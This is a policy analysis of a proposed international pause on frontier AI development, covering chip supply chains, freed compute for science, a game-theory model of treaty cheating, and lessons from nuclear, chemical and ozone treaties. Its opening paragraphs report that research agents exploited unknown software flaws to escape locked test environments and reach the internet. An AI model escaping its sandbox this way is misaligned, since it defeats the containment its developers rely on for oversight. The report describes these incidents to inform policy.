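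The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal inference on its frontier models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company resumed both on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it still ran some agents to test whether they could escape its locked research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before ending the pause.

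Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning in August, after its models had reached outside computers during tests. It then delayed the first large training run of its next frontier model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In late November, Amodei said the delay would be at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees were moving to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. Anthropic kept selling its existing models and had released two new ones on November 9.

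These pauses show that a company can stop one kind of work for weeks and keep serving customers. They also support the view that banning only large training runs delays research by less time than the ban lasts. Neither company has reported idle chips, and with customers waiting, neither had much reason to leave chips unused.

These pauses are poor evidence of what a treaty would do. Suppliers still got paid, so the effect of a years-long pause on contracts and loans remains untested. Outsiders also can't confirm what stopped. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the skeptical newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. It still argues that something in the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

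Investors' reaction is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that pauses could leave it behind competitors. A treaty that paused every developer would remove that risk, but not the loss of future products.

### Could scientists use the idle chips?

Scientists could use some of them, but even the largest biology models would fill very little of the space. Take a site with 200,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed:

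200,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10^19 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (7.9 × 10^19) ≈ 12,600 seconds, or three and a half hours

At 15% utilization, the low end of the range that Denain and Wu use for large training runs, it would take a little over nine hours. These figures account only for total work. A real run would take longer, because training steps depend on one another and training a single model can't make good use of 200,000 chips at once.

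By the same measure, Evo 2 would take about eight hours to train. The three biology models above MIRI's limit, Evo 2, EDEN and ESM3, would take less than 19 hours together. In a year, the site could do enough computing to train 1,100 models the size of Evo 2. A halt to frontier research would free at least 15 times as many chips as the site has.

Running models wouldn't use enough computing power either. At one second per structure, the 1.1 billion predictions in the ESM Atlas would take the site an hour and a half. Drug screening and protein design could use more, because a team can keep generating and testing candidates on a computer. But someone eventually has to make the best candidates in a laboratory, and laboratories can't grow as fast as a computing budget.

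Extra chips would not relieve the shortage of training data in biology and weather forecasting. Few research groups also have engineers who can keep a training run going on thousands of chips, though a pause might free some such engineers from the AI companies.

Money would also be short. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, renting the site would cost $2.6 billion to $5.3 billion a year, more than any university could afford. But if an AI company already owes the rent, the main extra cost of lending idle chips to scientists is electricity. At OpenAI's average power use per H100-equivalent and $60 a megawatt-hour, electricity for the whole site would cost a little over $100 million a year. Governments could pay this, and a treaty could oblige owners to offer part of their idle capacity for the cost of the electricity.

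Some scientific software would run badly on these data centers' AI chips, which are fastest with numbers stored in 16 bits or fewer. Many physics and chemistry simulations need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. An H100 does at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, and the gap is much wider on some newer AI chips.

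Even so, 200,000 H100s would be a huge machine for simulations. The quantum-chemistry calculations behind Meta's OMol25 dataset took at most about 10^24 operations. At 10% of their 64-bit speed, the chips could repeat those calculations in about nine days, though programmers would first have to rewrite the software, much of which was designed for ordinary processors. Simulation may be the best scientific use of the chips, since it produces new training data as well as results.

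Existing general models could use more of the data center capacity freed by a pause than narrow models could. If a treaty allowed inference, thousands of laboratories could each run hundreds of agents, as Anthropic did in its search for unusual enzymes. Governments would still have to prevent those agents from being used for AI research.

If research stopped, most of the freed chips would probably stay idle for a while, and idle chips are a danger to the treaty. A government that took over the 200,000-chip site could pass MIRI's limit in an afternoon, match the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about 12 hours, and match a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 73 days. Inspectors who visited once a month would miss the smaller runs. Owners would have to keep only as many chips in service as customers and scientists could use, and disconnect the rest or cut the fast links between them.

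## What would a pause do to chip production and fabs?

Disconnecting idle chips would not help for long if factories kept making more, so a treaty also needs rules for chip production. If governments only tracked new chips, hospitals and universities could keep buying them, but the total number of chips in the world would keep growing. Limiting production would hurt chipmakers far more than tracking would, but it would give each country more time to respond if the other cheated.

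### From lithography machine to accelerator

Nvidia designs its accelerators and pays other companies to make them. The work starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced processors. Memory companies, led by South Korea's SK hynix, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data. In packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its HBM on a common base. Server makers then build the finished accelerators into machines for data centers.

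Nvidia depends on AI most directly. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, it got $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue (93%) from data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia had also committed $390 billion to future supplies and capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. The latest increase was mostly for memory.

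TSMC reports revenue for high-performance computing, a broader category than AI. It supplied 68% of third-quarter revenue, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Its share a year earlier was 57%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* notes that the category also includes processors for PCs and game consoles, so AI's share is lower. But high-performance computing accounted for about 95% of TSMC's revenue growth over the year, while phone chips brought in slightly under $10 billion in both quarters.

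SK hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit and expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (SK hynix, 2026). Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) reports that customers want twice as much HBM as the company can deliver. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company told investors its memory was "effectively sold out" through 2029. That claim includes deals still under discussion, and signed contracts cover a little over half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity.

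AI affects ASML through the plans of the chipmakers it sells to. Processor makers bought 54% of its equipment in the third quarter and memory makers bought 46% (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said customers were raising their forecasts mainly because of their views on AI investment (International Business Times Australia, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). ASML delivered 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and expects to make about 65 in 2026, and its expansion plans imply about 110 in 2028 (DonanımHaber, *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor*, 2026).

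All four companies are therefore building for demand that a pause would reduce. If AI laboratories slowed their work on new models, chipmakers "would feel it quickly", the market analyst Zavier Wong said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

### What else could the factories make?

Lithography machines and processor fabs could switch to other products fairly easily, because the same production line can print many different designs. TSMC's most advanced lines already make phone processors as well as AI chips. Finding buyers would be harder. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing was about $32 billion in the third quarter. If half of that disappeared, phone makers would have to spend 2.6 times as much on processors to replace it. Lower prices would sell some extra phones, but far too few to make up the difference. Cars account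 for only 4% of TSMC's revenue, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026), and many car chips are made on older production lines.

Memory would be easier to sell. HBM consists of DRAM, the working memory in phones, cars and ordinary computers, and AI demand has left other buyers short of it. SK hynix's DRAM prices rose by a high-20s percentage in one quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, partly blamed expensive components for weakness in consumer markets (Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026)). A memory company that lost AI orders could make more ordinary DRAM, and phone makers and universities would pay less for it. But much of the equipment for stacking HBM and joining it to processors would have fewer other uses, and finished accelerators can't be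 turned into phone chips.

Fabs could also make processors for scientific computers, with more circuits for the 64-bit arithmetic that many simulations need. Chip companies would have to design them first, and scientists buy too few to fund a new design every year or two. Scientists now benefit from the enormous sums that AI companies spend on Nvidia's chips. If a pause cut that spending, scientists would probably get cheaper hardware at first but slower improvement later.

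### Track every chip

MIRI's draft treaty would let production continue under supervision. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the fab through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared facility. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. In late 2025, they estimated that TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced processors and that probably only two or three plants could run the process behind most AI chips. Inspectors could recognize AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity and their matrix-multiplication circuits. The monitoring job is growing, however, because TSMC has about 20 fabs under construction.

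A university could keep buying AI chips, because the draft presumes that sales within member countries will be approved. Anyone moving AI chips would have to give officials 14 days' notice, and officials would count broken chips as working until they had certified that the chips were destroyed. One article lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, but another requires inspectors to track new chips until they are in declared clusters. Read literally, these articles would let a small laboratory keep its old chips on site but not install new ones there. Negotiators could fix this by registering small buyers.

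The rules for manufacturing equipment are much stricter. The United States and China would both have to agree to every sale of equipment for making AI chips, even a sale within one country. The same EUV machines make phone chips and AI chips, so China could block a machine for a fab in Arizona that mostly made phone processors. Member countries would also need authorization to sell non-member countries any chip made with 28-nanometer or newer technology, including the main processor in most smartphones.

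The draft's restriction on AI chip research also covers research into better ways of making the chips. Scher and colleagues worry that a secret data center would be easier to hide if its chips used less electricity. Under the restriction, accelerators would stop improving for permitted users too. A weather service that wanted twice the computing power would have to buy twice as many chips and pay for the electricity to run them.

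The restriction might hold back phones too, since a better manufacturing process usually improves both phone chips and AI chips. ASML plans to sell a machine in early 2027 that prints 260 wafers an hour, up from 230. The draft doesn't specify whether developing such a machine would count as restricted research. A narrower rule against better AI chip designs would do less harm to other industries, although new manufacturing processes could still make AI chips somewhat faster.

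### Limit or stop production

The draft also allows the United States and China to set a yearly limit on AI chip production, if both agree. The limit would let owners replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but not build up a stockpile.

Even a treaty that let factories replace worn-out chips could cut production sharply. Suppose that without a treaty, the world's stock of AI computing power would double in a year, and that chips last five years. Factories would normally have to produce at least as much computing power as already existed. Replacing only worn-out chips would take a fifth of that amount, so production would fall by at least 80%. Nvidia expects to take $203 billion of its committed supplies in its next fiscal year, and after such a cut it would have to renegotiate many of those contracts or pay for parts it couldn't use.

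Scher and colleagues would consider a complete ban on new AI chips if tracking proved impossible. Inspectors would still have to check that fabs were making only other kinds of chips. A more drastic version would also dismantle existing AI chips and the fabs that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips because they have beneficial uses.

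Scientists could cope with a production ban for several years if governments gave them the chips freed by a halt to frontier research. The halt would free 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, 1 to 1.3 million would still work after five years, far more than even the largest biology models need. Unless governments reserved a share for scientists, companies that serve chatbots could easily outbid universities for the chips.

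Limiting chip production but allowing a small quota for science would be safer than relying on old chips. Keeping 200,000 scientific accelerators in service would take about 40,000 new ones a year. The quota might also have to include some ordinary graphics cards, because the draft's definition of AI chips can cover hardware that people adapt for AI.

### Allow only chips with built-in verification

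A third option is to permit only new chips that can prove how their owners use them. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that built-in controls able to withstand covert tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress over the following year, so they still expected development to take two to five years, plus time for manufacturing. Less secure versions might be ready within months. A treaty that required the strongest controls from its first day would therefore stop production for years.

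Once the controls worked, inspectors could monitor chips remotely, so scientists at a hospital could keep a large cluster in their own building instead of moving it to a declared facility. But MIRI's draft would let officials switch chips off remotely if they couldn't verify compliance. A technical fault that prevented verification could then interrupt a weather forecast, so essential services would need a backup or a guaranteed delay before a shutdown.

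The three options work best in sequence. Governments could track all new chips from the start, limit how fast the total grows, and relax that limit for chips with built-in verification once both countries had tested them.

### Would chips pile up during a pause?

One argument against a pause is that computing capacity could keep growing, allowing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. If the world's capacity doubled every year, it would be eight times as large after a three-year pause. Developers could then build far more capable models without first studying intermediate ones. If the treaty collapsed, they could do this without warning. Better training methods found during the pause would make the jump larger.

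A production limit would remove most of this danger. Even without one, companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for frontier research, although demand for inference might keep the total growing. Governments could also raise the training limit in steps, so nobody could legally use all the chips at once. None of this would help if one country had been hiding chips.

Supporters of a pause can also reply that developers would have had the extra chips anyway, so the jump would bring them back toward where they would have been, but with more years of safety research behind them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, simulated pauses in which computing kept growing and developers used the larger stock when they restarted. In these simulations, the chance of catastrophe was 80% if two countries raced, 27% if both first paused for a year and 7% if they first paused for two years.

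These simulation results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first, which is disputed, is that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. The second is that the first country to finish developing advanced AI ends the danger from the other. If both countries instead carry on until they finish, a two-year pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%.

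### Why growing computing power shortens the time to respond

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, focuses mainly on what happens before a pause ends. He imagines two countries when AI has begun to automate AI research, with the follower six months behind the leader. Computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year at a given level of AI capability.

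The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. This learning closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so if the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it catches up. The follower, which started six months behind, therefore takes 12 months to catch up.

Suppose both countries agree to pause for 36 months, and the follower secretly resumes work. If it resumes immediately, it catches up in 12 months. If it waits a year, it has more computing power and needs only 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7. The leader must discover the secret program and restart its own within that time. Two years into the pause, the leader has less than half as long to respond as it did at the start, even though the gap between their AI systems is the same.

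Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. He assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while one that keeps waiting as the other advances gets 0.6. He calculates these from chosen values for survival, control of AI, development costs and the risk of catastrophe. A cheater caught in time faces a race, worth 1.0. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating has an expected value of:

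*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2

This equals 2.5, the value of complying, when *p* is about 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter a government that follows these payoffs even if it would miss two-thirds of secret programs. But if a government cheats anyway, monitoring this weak would probably miss its program.

The shorter the time to respond, the more monitoring is necessary to reach 32%. If monitoring uncovers cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of catching it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between pausing together and racing. That limits *m* to 0.0556, so *w* must be at least:

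0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower needs less than 6.89 months to catch up. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need.

Gan describes his numbers as illustrative. Changing them one at a time shows how much the date depends on them:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
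| Computing doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the model's range |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes 2 months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The leader's secret program also speeds up as computing grows | 12.4 |
| AI takes 36 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts, instead of 18 | 19.1 |

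The results also depend on how dangerous a race would be. At the 80% risk used in Gan's simulation, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not be believable until safety research had made a race less deadly. Cooperation would then be possible only from about month 6 to month 10.

Less visibly, Gan assumes that the follower's own research is only as strong as what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing. That seems far too low for China, whose companies have trained models close to the frontier. If the figure were about 18%, with the same six-month gap, cooperation could last only 2.5 months. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in his main example the leader would still reach the final level of AI first.

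The assumed growth in computing, a doubling every six months, is probably too fast for a real pause. It amounts to a fourfold increase each year, while Nvidia's data-center revenue roughly doubled over the past year. Computing can grow faster than revenue because newer chips provide more of it for the same money, but a pause would reduce demand for chips, and MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into better ones.

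Gan's formula for two equally advanced countries can be used to test the effect of slower growth in computing. If a 12-month lead is decisive, cooperation lasts 12.4 months when computing doubles every six months, about 22 months when it doubles every year, and 41 months, longer than the pause itself, when it doubles every two years. If computing does not grow at all, the time to respond stops shrinking. This is the strongest reason to add a production limit to chip tracking.

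### China's separate chip industry

China would need its own arrangements because it is building a supply chain separate from the one that runs through Nvidia and TSMC. Nvidia's revenue forecast assumes no sales of data-center computing chips to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). IO+'s *ASML raises revenue forecast amid sustained AI demand* (2026) reports that export rules already keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and that a proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would restrict more of the company's machines. China still bought 23% of the equipment ASML sold in the third quarter, worth about €1.9 billion.

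Chinese fabs can make some AI chips without EUV lithography machines by using older machines to print the finest layers in several passes, though this costs more. Inspectors who concentrated on EUV machines would miss these fabs. They would need access to ordinary Chinese fabs, including some that mainly make chips for phones and other products.

A production limit would raise the question of who may own how many chips. If each country could only replace the chips it already had, the United States would keep its lead while the treaty lasted. The research restriction could add to that advantage. The draft does not make clear whether a Chinese company would break the rule by developing a manufacturing process that TSMC already uses. If so, the treaty would stop China from catching up in making chips, including those for phones and cars.

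Negotiators could instead let China build chips until it reached an agreed ceiling. That would be fairer, but in Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks as the follower's computing gets closer to the leader's. At his baseline monitoring cost, no agreement could begin with a follower that had equal computing and was six months behind, but one could at half that cost. Cheaper monitoring would therefore have to come before equal ceilings. The United States could also narrow the gap by permanently dismantling some of the chips left idle by a halt to frontier research, so China would need to build fewer new ones.

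## Have earlier treaties banned one use of a technology and protected the others?

Several treaties have banned one use of a technology and protected others. Civilian nuclear power and the chemical industry continued under treaties that banned weapons made from the same materials. An exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions lasted only two decades, because nobody could tell a peaceful device from a bomb. This history supports exempting protein and weather models from an AI pause, but not a general model that someone uses for science.

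### Nuclear power under inspection

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, members that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise never to make or acquire one, whatever its purpose. But Article IV gives every member an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, according to the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

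Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Operators report how much uranium they have and how far they have enriched it, and inspectors measure the material to check. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, because a laboratory can find particles of enriched uranium long after enrichment has stopped. In 2025, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The treaty permits nuclear power, and about 30 countries now generate it. High costs and accidents have held back reactor building far more than inspections have.

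The system has failed in other ways. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program while inspectors checked the material it had declared. The program came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that accept them. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets any member leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

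Iran is the contested case. The NPT bans bombs but sets no limit on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapons usually need about 90%. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67% takes about 64% of the work needed to reach 90%, and enriching it to 60% takes about 98%, according to the standard formula for separating isotopes with 0.3% left in the waste. A country can therefore do nearly all the enrichment work for a bomb under inspection.

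A 2015 agreement, now defunct, limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67%. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites, and inspectors have not seen the stockpile since. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is a failure of inspection, not evidence of diversion. Iran's deputy foreign minister has said that inspectors may not enter the damaged sites until the war that began in February 2026 ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*).

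Until the bombing, inspectors could measure how close Iran was to a weapon, but they couldn't lengthen the time it would need to build one. A treaty that left millions of idle AI chips in place would have the same weakness. Weekly counts would not lengthen the time a government needed to misuse the chips, but disconnecting them would.

### The exemption for peaceful explosions

Soviet and American engineers once hoped to use nuclear explosions for mining, excavation and underground storage. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* counts 122 such explosions between 1965 and 1988, for 13 kinds of work. In 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to cap underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the right to larger peaceful explosions, so the two governments negotiated a separate treaty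 for them, which they signed in 1976.

The negotiators could not find a way to permit larger peaceful explosions without helping weapon designers, so they gave each peaceful explosion the same 150-kiloton cap, according to the State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*. A project could set off several at once, up to 1,500 kilotons in total, if the other side could measure each one.

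Inspections became stricter as the explosions got larger. Below 100 kilotons, the country conducting the explosion only had to supply data. From 100 to 150 kilotons, observers attended if both sides agreed they were needed. For groups of explosions above 150 kilotons, observers had the right to measure each explosion on site, and above 500 kilotons they could also install seismometers to detect any extra explosion hidden among the rest. Negotiators could also scale AI inspections by size, with a chip count for a hospital and re-runs of the training for a project the size of Evo 2.

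The cap on peaceful nuclear explosions barely restricted the permitted users. Most Soviet peaceful explosions were between 2 and 20 kilotons, and the United States had already stopped its own in 1973. Environmental objections ended the Soviet program in 1988, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

The cap did little to restrict weapon designers either. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised it overnight because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. The limit took effect almost two years after the signing, and the United States used the time to test warheads two to seven times as powerful as the cap. An AI treaty with a distant starting date would encourage the same rush, with each developer trying to finish its largest training run before the treaty took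 effect.

#### Arguing over the measurements

Both countries observed the limits for 14 years before ratifying them, and argued about compliance for much of that time. Stations outside the Soviet Union recorded the seismic waves from each test, and analysts estimated its yield, *q*, from the magnitude, *M*:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + a correction for local geology

The constants *A* and *B* came largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the seismic waves. Without a correction for this, the formula overestimates the size of explosions elsewhere. It gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. According to a statement published by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates of large Soviet tests were uncertain by a factor of two in 1974, and later methods reduced the uncertainty to about 30%.

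In the 1980s the American government called Soviet violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty "likely". With better estimates, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major violation and found the record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban had exaggerated the uncertainty to delay it. Paine worked for an environmental group that favored a ban, but the committee's finding supports at least part of their argument.

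New rules in 1990 added on-site inspections for weapon tests above 35 kilotons. The committee then found that, to hide a 300-kiloton test, the Soviet Union would have to spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars digging a cavern. It judged the rules good enough because cheating, though still possible, would be slow, expensive and risky.

The two governments had also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because nobody can predict a yield exactly. MIRI's draft has no such allowance. Adding one for small overruns would be sensible, since ESM3 finished only 7% above the draft's limit.

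#### Closing the exemption

India undermined the idea of a peaceful nuclear explosion when it conducted one in May 1974. *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* instructed American diplomats to say that no country without nuclear weapons could develop a peaceful nuclear device without also acquiring a potential bomb.

When negotiators drafted a complete test ban in the 1990s, China fought to keep the exemption for peaceful explosions. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country could not give up a potentially useful technology forever. According to UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks, Iran offered a compromise that would let four-fifths of the members approve an explosion if they were satisfied it was purely peaceful. Several governments liked this because they assumed nobody would ever meet the condition. Campaigners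 objected that it would give weapon laboratories a reason to keep designing devices to meet it.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, as the campaigners wanted. Any member may ask a review conference to reconsider peaceful explosions, but allowing them would require consensus at the conference and then an amendment accepted by all members. China could therefore say that peaceful explosions might still be allowed one day. The American government concluded, in an analysis reproduced in FAS's *Article VIII*, that there is no known way to keep a peaceful explosion from having military benefits.

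A scientific exemption for frontier models would have the same flaw as one for peaceful nuclear explosions. A frontier model used to search for enzymes can also write training code, just as a nuclear device used to dig a canal can destroy a city. A rule modeled on Iran's compromise would allow general models once developers had proved they posed no danger in AI research, which would give laboratories a reason to keep building them. A protein model cannot write code, so it differs much more from a frontier model than a peaceful nuclear explosive did from a weapon.

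The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, which China denies. The treaty's monitoring stations recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but they were too weak for anyone to identify the cause with confidence, according to *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026). Inspectors can't visit the site until the treaty is in force.

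### Chemicals and germs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Nobody may make or keep them except for permitted purposes such as medicine, farming and industry, and then only in types and amounts that fit the purpose. Inspectors can't see a purpose, so the negotiators also sorted the riskiest chemicals into three lists, called schedules.

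Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one metric ton of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War that is now used to make plastics. A plant must declare its output of a Schedule 3 chemical above 30 metric tons a year, and sites that make more than 200 tons are open to inspection. Ordinary chemical companies rarely need international permission. They declare what they make, and inspectors visit some of them.

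Declarations and occasional inspections, as used for chemical plants, are a better model for permitted AI than MIRI's approval system, in which every training run above 10^22 FLOP needs two signatures. Inspection works for chemicals partly because an inspector can take a sample and find out what a plant is making. Developers of protein models could likewise declare their runs and accept occasional checks of the data and the finished model.

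The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, even one that is not on its schedules. Chlorine is unlisted because the world needs it to clean drinking water. After Syria joined the convention in 2013, international investigators concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on towns, which was a clear violation. Inspections had not prevented it, but the convention's wording left Syria no legal excuse. Miotti's ban on human-level AI would similarly cover systems that fall below any compute limit, because it applies at any FLOP.

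The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has nearly the same rule about purpose but no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992. Vaccine makers and hospitals carried on undisturbed throughout, so the treaty protected permitted uses very well, but it did little to stop weapons work.

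Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheaters and would expose companies' secrets. AI companies could make the same objections. An exemption for "scientific AI" that relied on a developer's word would be about as weak as the convention, which has no inspection system.

### Essential uses and the ozone layer

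Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits how much of these gases each country makes and uses. Rich countries had to stop nearly all production by 1996, while developing countries got longer deadlines and money to help them switch.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could ask for an essential-use exemption if a product was necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and had no workable alternative. A panel of technical experts assessed each request, and the treaty's member countries decided how much to allow. The exemptions mainly helped people with asthma, whose inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug. The exemptions shrank as companies developed other propellants, and the United States stopped sales of the most common CFC inhalers at the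 end of 2008. Patients kept their medicine, though many Americans paid more because the replacements were patented.

In 2018 American government scientists reported, based on air measurements, that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

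An AI treaty could borrow the expert panel, which would give a hospital or weather service a more predictable answer than two governments that could each veto a request without explanation. It could also borrow the question about alternatives, so that a laboratory that wanted to train a general model for biology would have to explain why a narrow model, or an existing general one, could not do the job. Sometimes the laboratory would have a good answer, as the team behind C2S-Scale might. Unlike CFCs, which had substitutes that did the same work, a better general model has no full substitute yet.

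### Does the comparison hold for AI?

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can measure | Amount and enrichment of uranium | Which chemical, and how much | Reported production, and gas in the air | Number of chips, and perhaps whether they are training |
| Main owners | Governments and utilities | Private companies | Private companies | Private companies |
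| What a cheater gains | A bomb | A weapon of limited military value | Cheaper foam | Possibly a decisive lead |

The biggest difference from nuclear treaties is in what inspectors can measure after the fact. Enriched uranium stays enriched, so an inspector who arrives a year late can still find it. But a chip used for a month on a forbidden training run looks the same as one used for weather forecasting, and the resulting weights can be hidden on a few disks. AI inspectors would therefore have to watch continuously or rely on records. A gap in access like the one in Iran would do more damage than it does to nuclear inspections, because inspectors could not reconstruct afterward what the chips had done.

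Private ownership is a smaller obstacle. Inspectors have visited privately owned chemical plants since the 1990s, under rules that let companies cover sensitive equipment and limit what inspectors see. AI companies have more to lose, because model weights are far easier to copy than a factory, but researchers have proposed guarded facilities for re-running computing jobs that would also protect company secrets during inspections.

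Updating a treaty quickly enough is harder. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in England in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add that family of poisons to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. That was quick for a treaty, but if AI training methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve almost twelvefold in 27 months. The Montreal Protocol allows faster changes, at least on paper. A two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing members can tighten limits on gases already covered, without each country having to ratify the change. A falling FLOP limit would need a similar process, or a schedule of reductions written into the treaty from the start.

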